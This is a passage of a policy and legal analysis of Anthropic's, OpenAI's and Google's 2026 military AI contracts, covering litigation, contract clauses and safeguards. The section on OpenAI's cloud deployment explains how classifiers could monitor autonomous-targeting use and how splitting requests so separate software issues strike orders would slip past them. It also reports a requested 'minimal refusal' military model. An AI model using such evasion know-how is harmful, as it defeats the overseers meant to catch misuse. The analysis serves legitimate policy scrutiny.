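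The timing can't settle the matter, because Amodei's statement of 26 February both refused the contract term and made public criticisms. Michael's memo is better evidence because it gives reasons. It lists the restrictive terms, the supposed approval role and the question about the operation, all of which support Katsas. But it also says that the risk grew as Anthropic used the talks for public relations and behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". An assessment of whether software is safe to use doesn't obviously need that sentence. The memo suggests that officials had both motives, and if they did, the outcome depends heavily on who has to prove what. Lin required the government to show that it would have done the same if Anthropic had kept quiet, and found that it had not shown this.

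The courts also differed over notice. The 2018 act normally requires the Pentagon to warn a supplier and hear its response before excluding it, but lets the Pentagon delay these steps when national security makes the exclusion urgent. Katsas found that the Pentagon had told Anthropic promptly and given it a fair opportunity to object. Lin, considering the other designation, saw no urgency. She relied partly on a decision the D.C. Circuit itself had made nine days earlier, in favour of a firm that the government had labelled a Chinese military company. The court had required the government to give the firm notice and a chance to answer the unclassified evidence before the label took effect.

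Anthropic might have used such a chance to correct the memo's central error, which was about whether the company could access a deployed model. One technical meeting could have been enough. Hegseth might still have excluded Anthropic, but he would have had to rely on the remaining reasons.

### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic accuses the majority of giving the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even where there is no sign of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with Supreme Court decisions, the circuit's own precedents and Lin's order. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports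 Anthropic's broader warning that American companies could be punished for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

Other technology companies share the concern. CCIA, a trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors unsure of their status. For example, a cloud company that limits how customers may use its service might now wonder whether the limit counts as manipulation.

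The full court had not announced a decision by late November. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, updated in mid-November, lists the case as ongoing. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Those reversals show that the judges are willing to overrule their colleagues, but the prediction would be stronger with a count of the similar requests they turned down.

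In April, the government appealed a preliminary injunction that Lin had issued in the California case on 26 March. Both sides then agreed to put the appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Lin's August order has since decided the merits, so an appeal against that order would now matter most.

For now, each side has part of what it wanted. Lin's ruling removes the legal basis for a government-wide ban and for Hegseth's attempt to stop contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit's ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it. A defence company could therefore use Claude in its payroll department but not in targeting software it sells to the Army.

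### What a supplier knows and what a commander needs

Anthropic's case is strongest on facts about its own product. The Pentagon tests each Claude model with prompts that imitate real tasks, and such tests are good at finding failures that testers anticipate. A developer has seen the model fail throughout training and in use by many other customers, so it probably knows of failures that a military tester would not think of. If Anthropic believes that Claude will sometimes mistake a timber lorry for a launcher with complete confidence, officers need to know this before they let the model fire.

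The better reason for a supplier to refuse a use outright, instead of only warning the Pentagon, is that the people in the lorry have no part in the contract and cannot accept the risk for themselves. A warning would let the Pentagon decide to accept the risk, much as armies sometimes exceed the stated safety limits of engines and vehicles in an emergency. The reason for refusing is moral as well as technical, and it invites the Pentagon's reply that elected officials should make such judgements.

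Anthropic also asked for less than its critics suggested. It did not seek to review targets, and Lin found no attempt to control operations beyond the two prohibitions. It had supplied the armed forces on those terms for two years, apparently with no recorded case of the prohibitions stopping a mission.

The Pentagon can make its case without proving that Anthropic would sabotage anything. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank, Thayer (2026) argues that Lin gave too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He had also filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. case, while fifteen supported Anthropic.

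A supplier's terms can create uncertainty even if the supplier never interferes with a deployed model. Commanders build plans around a tool months before they use it. If the terms contain a phrase such as "lethal autonomous warfare", a staff lawyer has to decide whether it covers a new plan, and the supplier's lawyers may disagree. An officer who fears breaching the terms may avoid a lawful use that would have saved soldiers' lives. The supplier can also withhold its next model, leaving the armed forces with an ageing one while an enemy upgrades. Because Claude was the language model inside Maven, the Pentagon could not replace it immediately.

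These are good reasons to negotiate hard, keep a second supplier ready, and eventually buy a different model. They are much weaker reasons to bar other contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work, and weaker still for Hegseth's attempt to cut the company off from its commercial customers. The government's own conduct further weakens the case for these measures. By April, White House officials were discussing working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and news reports said that the National Security Agency had begun to use it.

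Clearer drafting could have met some of the Pentagon's concerns. The parties could have defined autonomous warfare using Directive 3000.09, listed defensive exceptions in advance, and guaranteed that Anthropic would keep supplying the current model for a fixed period during any dispute. Michael's email of 4 March suggests that the two sides were close to agreement. But a definition tied to the directive would change whenever the Pentagon revised the directive, and no wording could have satisfied both sides, because Anthropic wanted to exclude some lawful uses and the Pentagon would not accept any such exclusion.

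Even a complete victory in court would leave Anthropic with limited control, because its two prohibitions apply only to Claude. They did not stop the Pentagon from seeking the same uses from other companies. Hegseth told Amodei in February that the department had many other suppliers and that none had raised Anthropic's concerns.

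## OpenAI's contract and the safeguards it runs itself

On 27 February 2026, hours after the Pentagon moved to exclude Anthropic, OpenAI agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. An earlier version of OpenAI's usage policy would have forbidden the deal. Until 10 January 2024, the policy prohibited "weapons development" and "military and warfare", according to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024). OpenAI then deleted "military and warfare" without announcing the change, during a rewrite that it said would make the policy clearer. It kept a rule against using its products to harm people, with developing or using weapons as an example. A spokesperson said the rule applied to armed forces too, but that the company wanted to do some national-security work, such as building cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's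 research agency.

Lucy Suchman, who has studied AI since the 1970s, told The Intercept that the narrower wording could let OpenAI support military operations as long as it stayed out of weapons in the strict sense. She thought this distinction disingenuous, because a command system is part of the weapon it controls. Her prediction has held up well. In December 2024 OpenAI and the weapons maker Anduril announced a partnership on drone defence, in which OpenAI's models would train on Anduril's data (Axios, *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan*, 2024). A Pentagon contract followed in June 2025. More recently, the Pentagon approved ChatGPT for unclassified work (Tucker, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, 2026). In November, NATO operators built AI agents in an exercise with OpenAI's help (Tucker, *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI*, 2026).

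### The public promise and the contract clause

In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI lists three "red lines" for its military work: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. OpenAI states the red line on weapons without exceptions, but the contract language it published on the same page has several.

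The clause lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", the term Anthropic refused. It adds that use must be consistent with "applicable law, operational requirements, and well-established safety and oversight protocols". *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) argues that these words add almost nothing, because "applicable law" repeats "lawful", "operational requirements" means whatever the military needs, and the military can write the protocols itself. The mention of protocols may add more than the paper allows, because OpenAI could argue that they include its own safeguards, though the published text doesn't define the phrase "oversight protocols".

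The next sentence provides that the system "will not be used to independently direct autonomous weapons", but only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". "Independently" suggests that the ban does not apply if a person takes even a small part in directing the weapon. The condition about human control weakens the ban further, because Directive 3000.09 permits a weapon to choose its own targets after a senior review. A Pentagon lawyer could therefore say that no policy requires human control over a weapon that has passed that review. The ban would still have some effect if the Pentagon had cleared a weapon only for attacks on targets that an operator selects, because Pentagon policy would then require a person to choose.

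The same sentence bars the system from taking over other high-stakes decisions that need a person's approval "under the same authorities", so the Pentagon's rules again determine how far the limit extends. The clause then cites the 25 January 2023 version of the directive, which requires AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems to undergo rigorous testing in realistic conditions. Testing might keep unreliable models out of weapons, but a model that passes could still choose targets without anyone's approval.

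Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, concludes in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) that the published text gives OpenAI no separate right to forbid a lawful use. But she sees some value in repeating the law in a contract. If the Pentagon breaks a law that the contract repeats, OpenAI can complain that the Pentagon has broken its agreement, whereas it could hardly go to court to defend other people's constitutional rights.

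### Three uses, two answers

Suppose a targeting cell uses an OpenAI model in its search for the missile launcher in the wooded valley. OpenAI's public promise and the contract clause lead to the same answer for two possible uses of the model, but to different answers for the third.

| Use | OpenAI's public promise | Published clause |
|---|---|---|
| The model ranks targets and an officer approves each strike | Allowed | Allowed |
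| An officer approves a target and the model assigns a drone to it | Apparently allowed | Allowed |
| The model directs a drone and chooses its target | Prohibited | Prohibited only where law or policy requires human control |

Using AI to rank targets is allowed because an officer formally decides, even if the officer spends 20 seconds on each target. For the same reason, OpenAI's third red line, on high-stakes automated decisions, doesn't cover ranking either.

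In the second case, the model might compare six drones by distance, fuel and munition, then send the most suitable one to the launcher. Under the Pentagon's definitions, the drone is semi-autonomous because an officer selected its target. But the launcher might drive off, and the drone's camera might then pick up a similar vehicle under trees a kilometre away. If the model identifies this vehicle as the same launcher and redirects the drone, no officer has approved that identification. The Pentagon could reply that the target is still the launcher the officer selected.

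OpenAI has already joined a project close to this case. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026), its technology would translate commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions for a swarm of drones. Two people familiar with the project said the technology would have no targeting authority and no part in operating the swarm. The technology is part of a bid led by Applied Intuition in a $100 million prize challenge, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*. The commander would still choose the target, but if the commander says "the lorry behind the school" and the model passes on the position of a different lorry, the result is the same as if the model had chosen the wrong target, unless someone checks the instruction.

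OpenAI says the third case cannot happen, but the published clause would apparently allow it if the drone had passed the Pentagon's senior review. An unpublished part of the contract may contain a firmer ban. In September, OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans told The Intercept that the signed agreement reflects all three red lines. But OpenAI chose which passage to publish in its own defence, and it would have had strong reason to include a firmer ban if there was one.

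### What OpenAI could detect on a classified network

OpenAI also relies on how it delivers its models, which run only in the cloud and not on "edge" devices, a category that can include drones and aircraft. It operates a "safety stack" of technical and human controls between the model and its users, including classifiers it can update. It says it will not supply models without safety training. Engineers with security clearances help the Pentagon use the system, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop". OpenAI claims that these arrangements let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines.

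If OpenAI's controls work as described, they are much stronger than Anthropic's, because Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude Gov or change a model after it was deployed.

Keeping OpenAI's model in the cloud rules out its use in one important kind of weapon, a drone that finds and attacks targets after the enemy has jammed its radio link. OpenAI makes the broader claim that fully autonomous weapons "would require edge deployment", meaning that the model would have to run on the weapon itself. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous writers who consulted a national-security lawyer, rejects this because a model in the cloud can steer a drone remotely, just as a human pilot can. The objection is right, because although a large model would be a poor choice for steering a drone through a dogfight, choosing a target doesn't always require speed. A circling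 drone could send a picture every ten seconds and receive either "wait" or "strike" in reply.

Running the model in the cloud would help in that case only because the pictures and replies pass through OpenAI's safeguards. A classifier might detect a steady stream of images from one drone, followed by orders to fire. Detection would be much harder if the model only answered "Is this a launcher?" and separate software turned each "yes" into an order, because that exchange could look the same as an analyst checking photographs.

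Classifiers are even less useful for judging the quality of human review. When a model ranks 400 candidates, a classifier can scan the list, but it can't detect whether the approving officer spent two hours or 20 seconds on each one. It also couldn't detect that a database entry for a naval building was out of date unless somebody had given it newer information.

False alarms are another difficulty. Suppose users send 100,000 requests a day and ten of them break the terms. A classifier that catches nine of the ten but also flags 1 per cent of the harmless requests would raise about 1,009 alerts, of which fewer than 1 per cent would be real breaches. If the classifier blocked everything it flagged, about 1,000 legitimate tasks a day would fail, and commanders would press OpenAI to loosen it. If it only raised alerts, somebody with clearance would have to read them. In its announcement, OpenAI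 does not say who receives such alerts, how long the network keeps the prompts, or whether the company's staff may read them.

Cleared engineers could fill some of these gaps. An engineer working beside a targeting cell might learn that other software uses the model's answers to fire weapons, or that officers approve whole lists of targets at once. But the Pentagon has more than two million service members and nearly 800,000 civilian staff, so a small team would see only a fraction of their work. Engineers can also observe only operations they have access to, and secrecy rules may stop them from telling colleagues at head office what they see. The lawyer whom the *Astral Codex Ten* writers consulted doubted that the Pentagon would keep OpenAI's people meaningfully involved in its most sensitive work. The engineers are also there to make the system useful to the unit, which conflicts with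 their role in monitoring its use.

### When a safeguard blocks a lawful request

A classifier that OpenAI controls could, in principle, block a use that the contract allows. *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees before the deal that the government would not force the company to make a model do something it refused to do. OpenAI says it has "full discretion" over its safety stack. Tillipman points out that outsiders cannot tell whether this discretion or the phrase "all lawful purposes" prevails when the two conflict, because the relevant contract terms are not public.

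In *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026), Tillipman notes that Hegseth told officials in a January memorandum to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". She reads these constraints as including technical safeguards as well as contract terms. If an updated classifier blocked a targeting task, the Pentagon could also invoke NSPM-11's rule against suppliers degrading mission-critical systems.

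Altman seems to think the Pentagon puts up with the safeguards. He told staff in March that he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough for the government to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". He expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted. OpenAI's leverage would therefore shrink if a less restrictive competitor's models caught up with its own. Altman also said that employees "do not get to make operational decisions", according to NDTV's *Sam Altman Tells Staff OpenAI Has No Say Over Pentagon Decisions*.

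This arrangement seems inconsistent with the Pentagon's fear that Anthropic might change its model's behaviour during a battle, because OpenAI says it can update its classifiers while the Pentagon is using the system. If the D.C. Circuit is right that built-in restrictions can make a supplier a risk, its reasoning could apply to OpenAI at least as easily. The Pentagon may trust OpenAI more, or the unpublished terms may limit what the company can change.

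OpenAI says it could end the agreement if the Pentagon broke the terms. That would be a weak remedy, because the strike would be over by the time the company found out and acted. Under ordinary federal contracts, a supplier usually has to keep working during a dispute and seek money afterwards. The Pentagon made its 2025 agreements with the AI developers as "other transactions", a more flexible arrangement in which the parties' rights in a dispute depend on what they negotiated. Even a clear right to leave might not help much. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that if Anthropic had told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would have used "government powers" to keep the model until it had a replacement.

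### Whether the clause fixes today's law

Because Trump has ordered the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09, it matters whether OpenAI's contract refers to the old version or its replacement. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", so the Pentagon must keep to the current standards even if the government later relaxes them. Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national-security partnerships, wrote that the company intended "applicable law" to mean the law at the time of signing.

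Howard and Versweyveld argue that the published wording of OpenAI's contract does not lock in the law and policy in force when it was signed. The contract permits "all lawful purposes" without tying that phrase to the law on a particular date. They read the sentence citing the 2023 directive as a description of existing policy, not as a commitment about future policy. They also cite a long line of decisions in which courts judged an act by the law in force when it was performed. In *Louisville & Nashville Railroad v. Mottley* (1911), a railway had settled an injury claim in 1871 by giving a couple free travel for life. Congress banned free passes in 1906, and the Supreme Court ruled that the railway no longer had to honour the promise. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), savings banks had agreed to follow "applicable" statutes and regulations. On Howard and Versweyveld's account, the court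 held that this included future rules.

Contracts can include a "freezing clause", under which only the law in force on the day of signing applies. These clauses appear mainly in international investment agreements. Howard and Versweyveld found none in the contract text OpenAI published and doubt that a court would enforce one against the US government.

Their reading of the text is convincing, but the court cases prove less than they suggest. The railway could not keep its promise without breaking the new law, whereas the Pentagon could relax its directive and still lawfully apply the stricter 2023 standard to OpenAI's models. A customer may promise to use a product more cautiously than the law requires, and such a promise would not stop Congress from legislating. *Winstar* even helps OpenAI somewhat, because the government may owe damages when a change in the law breaks its contractual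 promise. Whether the Pentagon has promised to keep to the stricter standard depends on the wording. Tillipman thinks the dated reference gives OpenAI's reading limited support, but that the unpublished terms would have to confirm it.

Even if OpenAI is right, the contract would freeze very little about human control. The date appears only in the sentence on testing, and the sentence on directing weapons refers to "Department policy" with no date. The 2023 directive also permits autonomous weapons, so freezing it would preserve that permission. At best, the Pentagon would have to keep testing weapons that use OpenAI's models to the 2023 standard. That would be useful while the Pentagon wants to shrink its testing office, but it would not require a person to approve a strike.

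### The amendments of March 2026

The agreement drew immediate criticism. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position, and a user boycott helped make Claude the most popular app in Apple's store. *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Altman admitted the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". On 2 March OpenAI published two new sentences for the contract, both about surveillance rather than weapons.

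The first provision bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The second extends this to "deliberate" tracking with personal data that the government buys. That closed a gap, since American authorities can lawfully buy such data from brokers, as Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Fortune (2026). But a former Pentagon official who had worked on military AI told The Intercept, for *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026), that the word "intentional" was a "get out of jail free card". For example, an analyst might ask a model to map a foreign arms dealer's contacts, receive files on 300 Americans, and could then say that the dealer was the only intended subject.

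OpenAI also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, "like the NSA", would not use the service without a new agreement. Read broadly, this would also exclude the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which works on Maven and analyses much of the imagery used to find targets. But a targeting cell in a combatant command could still give that agency's reports to an OpenAI model, so the exclusion would restrict who may use the model more than what officers may use it for.

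Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, did not believe the contract contained the exclusion, because it would keep OpenAI out of urgent intelligence work on the war with Iran. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, but his doubt has some support, since neither of the published sentences mentions intelligence agencies. The parties had reportedly not yet formally signed the revised agreement on 3 March, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026). Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, said only publishing the whole contract could settle such questions. Mulligan had promised a fuller explanation of the terms, but then told a critic she did not feel "obligated to share contract language".

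### The papers released in September

The Intercept obtained part of the contract in September through its lawsuit. The papers include the amendment of 27 February, which allowed the classified deployment. The amendment has a section called "System Oversight", which the government blacked out completely. The section might confirm OpenAI's right to run its classifiers, or it might give the Pentagon the power to overrule them. The papers released for Google and xAI have no such section, but this is weak evidence of a difference between the companies, because The Intercept was still waiting for those two companies' agreements on classified networks.

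The amendment is clearer about OpenAI's engineers, who "can be deployed to warfighting support settings", including combatant commands. Central Command, which ran the bombing of Iran, is a combatant command. The visible text describes the engineers' job as helping government employees install and use the system. An engineer posted there might well notice a misuse that a classifier had missed, but might also help improve the software that ranks targets.

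The most disputed document is a version of the contract labelled "P00003". According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, this version required OpenAI to test and refine "Mission Models", defined as models for national-security work that "have minimal refusal rates". A separate page signed by both sides on 6 February shows that OpenAI agreed to some version of P00003 that day.

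OpenAI says the paper was an early draft, that it rejected the phrase, and that the Pentagon agreed to remove it. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase does not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI. The government's handling of the paper makes these denials harder to assess. The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none of those it received is marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the paper was the signed version, took that back hours later, and eventually said it was not the final one. The lawyer promised the correct document but gave no date.

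Both parties to the contract now agree that an official released the wrong file. Their explanation is probably correct, since that mistake is easy to make, though the word "active" leaves open what earlier contracts contained. It also means that the Pentagon did ask for a model that rarely refuses, because OpenAI says it rejected the Pentagon's proposal.

The request may have had a legitimate purpose. The public version of ChatGPT declined when The Intercept asked it to help prioritise targets for drone strikes, and a model that refused such requests on a military network would be useless for lawful targeting work. Heidy Khlaaf, who once worked at OpenAI, thinks the phrase probably means "little or no safeguards", but OpenAI could train a model to refuse less often and still screen its requests with strict classifiers. The safeguards would then depend much more on those classifiers and on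 whoever has the final say over them. The February amendment has a section with the same heading as the disputed passage, but the government blacked out its entire text.

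## How Google moved from a weapons ban to lawful government use

In 2018, Google gave up its work on Maven and promised not to build AI for weapons. In April 2026, it reportedly agreed to adjust its safeguards when the government asks. OpenAI, by contrast, says it has full discretion over its safeguards on the Pentagon's classified networks.

### What the 2018 principles ruled out

Google's part of Maven was software that analysed drone footage. About 4,000 employees signed a petition against the contract, according to IBTimes UK's *Incredibly Ashamed*. Fortune (2018) reported that "dozens" also resigned, though later accounts mention only several. Google then decided not to renew the contract.

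In June 2018 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published a set of AI principles in a post titled *AI at Google*. The post listed four kinds of AI that Google would not design or deploy. It ruled out weapons and other technologies whose main purpose or use was to "cause or directly facilitate injury" to people, technology for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", and technologies whose purpose contravened international law and human rights. It also ruled out technologies likely to cause overall harm, unless Google believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.

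Google continued to do some military work under the principles. Pichai wrote that the company would keep helping armed forces with cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

They also did not clearly rule out targeting support. Google could have argued that a vision model labelling lorries in drone video was meant to save analysts' time. Its employees could have replied that the labels lead to strikes and so "directly facilitate injury". A general-purpose model such as Google's Gemini is even harder to classify, because few of its users want to hurt anyone. Google would probably have broken the 2018 rule if it had built a tool on Gemini for a targeting cell, but it might not have if it had given the Pentagon general access to the model, which the Pentagon could then use for targeting.

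The principles still led Google to drop its bid for a $10 billion contract in 2018, according to *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026). Alex Turner was a research scientist at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and resigned over the 2026 agreement, so his essay is a critic's account, though a detailed one. He also writes that DeepMind's founders sold the laboratory to Google in 2014 on a promise that its AI would never be used for military purposes.

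### From a list of exclusions to a balancing test

In a later version of its principles page, Google said that the excluded uses "may evolve" as the company gained experience. Google's cloud business was meanwhile selling DeepMind's technology to governments and armed forces, and in 2024 nearly 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter asking the company to drop its military contracts, TIME reported.

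On 4 February 2025 Google removed the exclusions for weapons and surveillance. Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, co-wrote the announcement. Google now decides by weighing each case. Tom Lue, a DeepMind vice president, told staff in January 2026 that the "north star" was whether "the benefits substantially exceed the risks", according to Claw Times, which summarises a Business Insider report on a recording of the meeting.

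Google had promised in 2018 to apply almost the same test to its AI work in general, but it also ruled out building weapons, whatever the benefit. Its policy now allows building a weapon if the benefit is large enough.

According to Turner, Hassabis defended the change by saying that Google needs to work with governments so that democratic values prevail. This is a respectable argument for supplying armed forces, and a country whose enemy has AI-assisted weapons may well need its best engineers to help build its own. But the 2018 principles already allowed much military work, so defending the change requires a reason to stop excluding weapons in particular. Turner replies that a company could serve democracies and still refuse some uses.

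Hassabis also told staff that the principles "haven't changed". That can be true only in the loose sense that Google always meant to do more good than harm. An employee who joined in 2019 because of the weapons exclusion would reasonably think the principles had changed.

### The agreement of April 2026

Google signed its classified agreement on 27 April 2026, according to a person cited in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The agreement amended its existing Pentagon contract. Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026) relays the first account of the terms, from the technology news site The Information. The Pentagon may use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose" on classified networks, which the Pentagon uses for work including mission planning and weapons targeting.

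The parties to the contract also agree that the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for," mass surveillance within the United States or autonomous weapons, "including target selection", unless there is "appropriate human oversight and control". Anthropic had prohibited both uses. Under another clause, Google has no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". Google must also help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request.

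A Pentagon official confirmed the deal's "lawful use" wording to the Washington Examiner for *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). The Information reported the text of the other clauses, but Reuters could not verify that report.

Google said in a statement that it was proud to support national security, and listed logistics, cybersecurity, diplomatic translation, fleet maintenance and the defence of critical infrastructure. It did not mention targeting, but the reported terms don't confine the Pentagon to those tasks. Google also said it remained committed to a "consensus" that AI "should not be used" for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. That wording is fairly close to the reported contract, whereas OpenAI's public red line on weapons is much firmer than the clause it published.

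Google called its arrangement "API access", meaning that the Pentagon's software sends requests to the model and receives answers. Google could screen such requests on its public service. Turner thinks that on a classified network the requests more likely go to Google-supplied servers inside a military data centre with no connection back to the company. He admits this is a guess, but it is plausible because an army is unlikely to send secret plans to a commercial data centre. If he is right, Google knows no more about what officers ask Gemini than Anthropic knew about how Claude Gov was used.

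### A prohibition, a statement of intent and a veto

Suppose officers connect a model to a drone, and the model identifies missile launchers and orders strikes without human approval. The supplier's options would depend on the kind of term in its contract.

| Kind of term | Typical wording | What the supplier could do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | The customer "will not" use the model this way | Complain of a breach, go to court or end the contract, usually after the strike |
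| Statement of intent | The model "is not intended for" this and "should not" do it | Object, but probably without any breach to point to |
| Veto | The supplier may stop a particular use | Block the strike beforehand, if it knows about it |

Google appears to have a statement of intent where Anthropic had two prohibitions. Anthropic had no veto, and Google's contract expressly rules out a veto over lawful operations. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) cites lawyers who say Google's wording puts the Pentagon under no enforceable obligation. In a contract, "should" normally expresses advice, while "shall" or "will" creates a duty.

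A statement of intent can still have some use. If another term were ambiguous, a court might interpret it using what both sides said they expected. If Gemini chose a wrong target and someone blamed Google, the company could also cite the statement as evidence that the Pentagon had agreed the model was not meant for such work, though this would protect Google more than the people near the target.

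The words "including target selection" in that sentence may refer only to a weapon that selects its own targets. On a broader reading, they cover any use of Gemini to select targets, including on a map like Maven's. The sentence would then extend to decision support, which Anthropic's prohibition on autonomous warfare does not cover. But even then, it would require only "appropriate" oversight, a word the Pentagon has never defined in its own directive. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to set a minimum through a "five-second rule" for AI weapons, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). The 20-second check that an Israeli officer described in Gaza would meet that minimum.

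The Pentagon's main objection to Anthropic's terms was that no supplier should hold a veto. Google's contract suggests a simple solution, which is to combine a binding prohibition with a clause denying the supplier a veto. The supplier would have no say during an operation but could go to court afterwards. The Pentagon would presumably answer that prohibiting something lawful still makes a commander's lawyers rule out a plan in advance. That is true, but the same objection applies to any limit, whether or not it lets the supplier interfere in battle.

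Google's filters might have limited how the Pentagon could use Gemini, but the contract obliges Google to adjust them. If the filters blocked a request to rank launchers, the Pentagon could ask Google to loosen them until the request went through. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Nolan that Google would have to remove any safeguard that blocked a lawful use, and that OpenAI's contract appeared to lack such a term. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, called Google's terms "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's on the available evidence. Bullock cautioned that OpenAI has published only a small part of its contract, and that other parts may undo its assurances.

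The duty also has a sensible purpose, since a model trained for the public may refuse routine military requests. But the same clause lets the government remove a safeguard that Google added because the model performs badly at a task.

### What Google's own review can still stop

Google can still refuse some military work. In February 2026, after an internal ethics review, it withdrew from the $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, Tom's Hardware reports, citing Bloomberg. OpenAI's technology is part of a bid in the same contest.

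The reviewers in that case had a named project with an obvious use. Under the April agreement, officers can start a new use of Gemini without proposing it to Google, so reviewers may have nothing to examine. Turner raises this as an objection to the balancing test, because a company cannot weigh the benefits and harms of uses it doesn't know about. Google could answer that it weighed the agreement as a whole, but it would then have had to estimate the harm from every lawful use in advance.

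### Why protest worked in 2018 and not in 2026

On the day Google signed, more than 600 employees sent Pichai a letter asking him to refuse all classified work. They argued that harmful uses could occur on classified networks "without our knowledge or the power to stop them". About a thousand people had signed by early May, a quarter of the number in 2018. Some staff had not heard of the letter or the deal, because Google never announced the deal to them.

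Turner had instead focused on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed a pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. He guessed that Pichai would ignore a petition but not the loss of someone so hard to replace. Dean publicly signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Turner also wrote 25 pages of contract terms that would have ruled out targeting without human control but allowed missile defence. A review body under the chief scientist would have advised on contracts and could have delayed a deal by at most ten days. Hassabis passed the proposal to senior policy staff, but Turner never received an assessment.

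The one measurable effect of the protests was to make some Pentagon officials reluctant to rely on Google. The New York Times reported in March, in a passage Turner reproduces, that these officials feared Google might withdraw again, because it had dropped a contract in 2018 and its researchers were now backing Anthropic. Their reluctance probably slowed the negotiations. It may also have made Google more willing to offer terms that left it little control, since it had more to prove than its rivals.

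Several factors may explain the different outcome. The Next Web argues that Google could give up a few million dollars of Pentagon revenue in 2018 with little effect on its business, whereas the classified AI market is now worth tens of billions. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened staff and that Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists they had used to organise. Google had also just seen the Pentagon designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk for refusing similar terms. Finally, the 2018 protesters were opposing an existing contract with a renewal date, while those in 2026 learned of theirs from the press.

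Several employees then resigned. René Mayrhofer, a director of security for the Android phone system, left with the complaint that became the title of Collins's *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass* (2026). Biddle's *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026) reports that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had worked on electricity grids, resigned in October over Google's contracts with the American and Israeli militaries. The BBC spoke to several others who had left or were leaving, according to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026). Dean left too, in August, but Turner acknowledges that no public evidence connects his departure with the Pentagon. Fortune (2026) lists a "bruising internal fight over defense contracts" among the sources of discontent at DeepMind, along with delayed models and the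 loss of well-known colleagues.

The remaining opponents have turned to unions. In May, DeepMind staff in Britain asked Google to recognise two unions to try to end American and Israeli military use of its AI, according to AFP's *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026). Google declined but offered talks through a mediation body, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). On 12 November, the unions asked a government committee to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot whose result would bind the company, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026).

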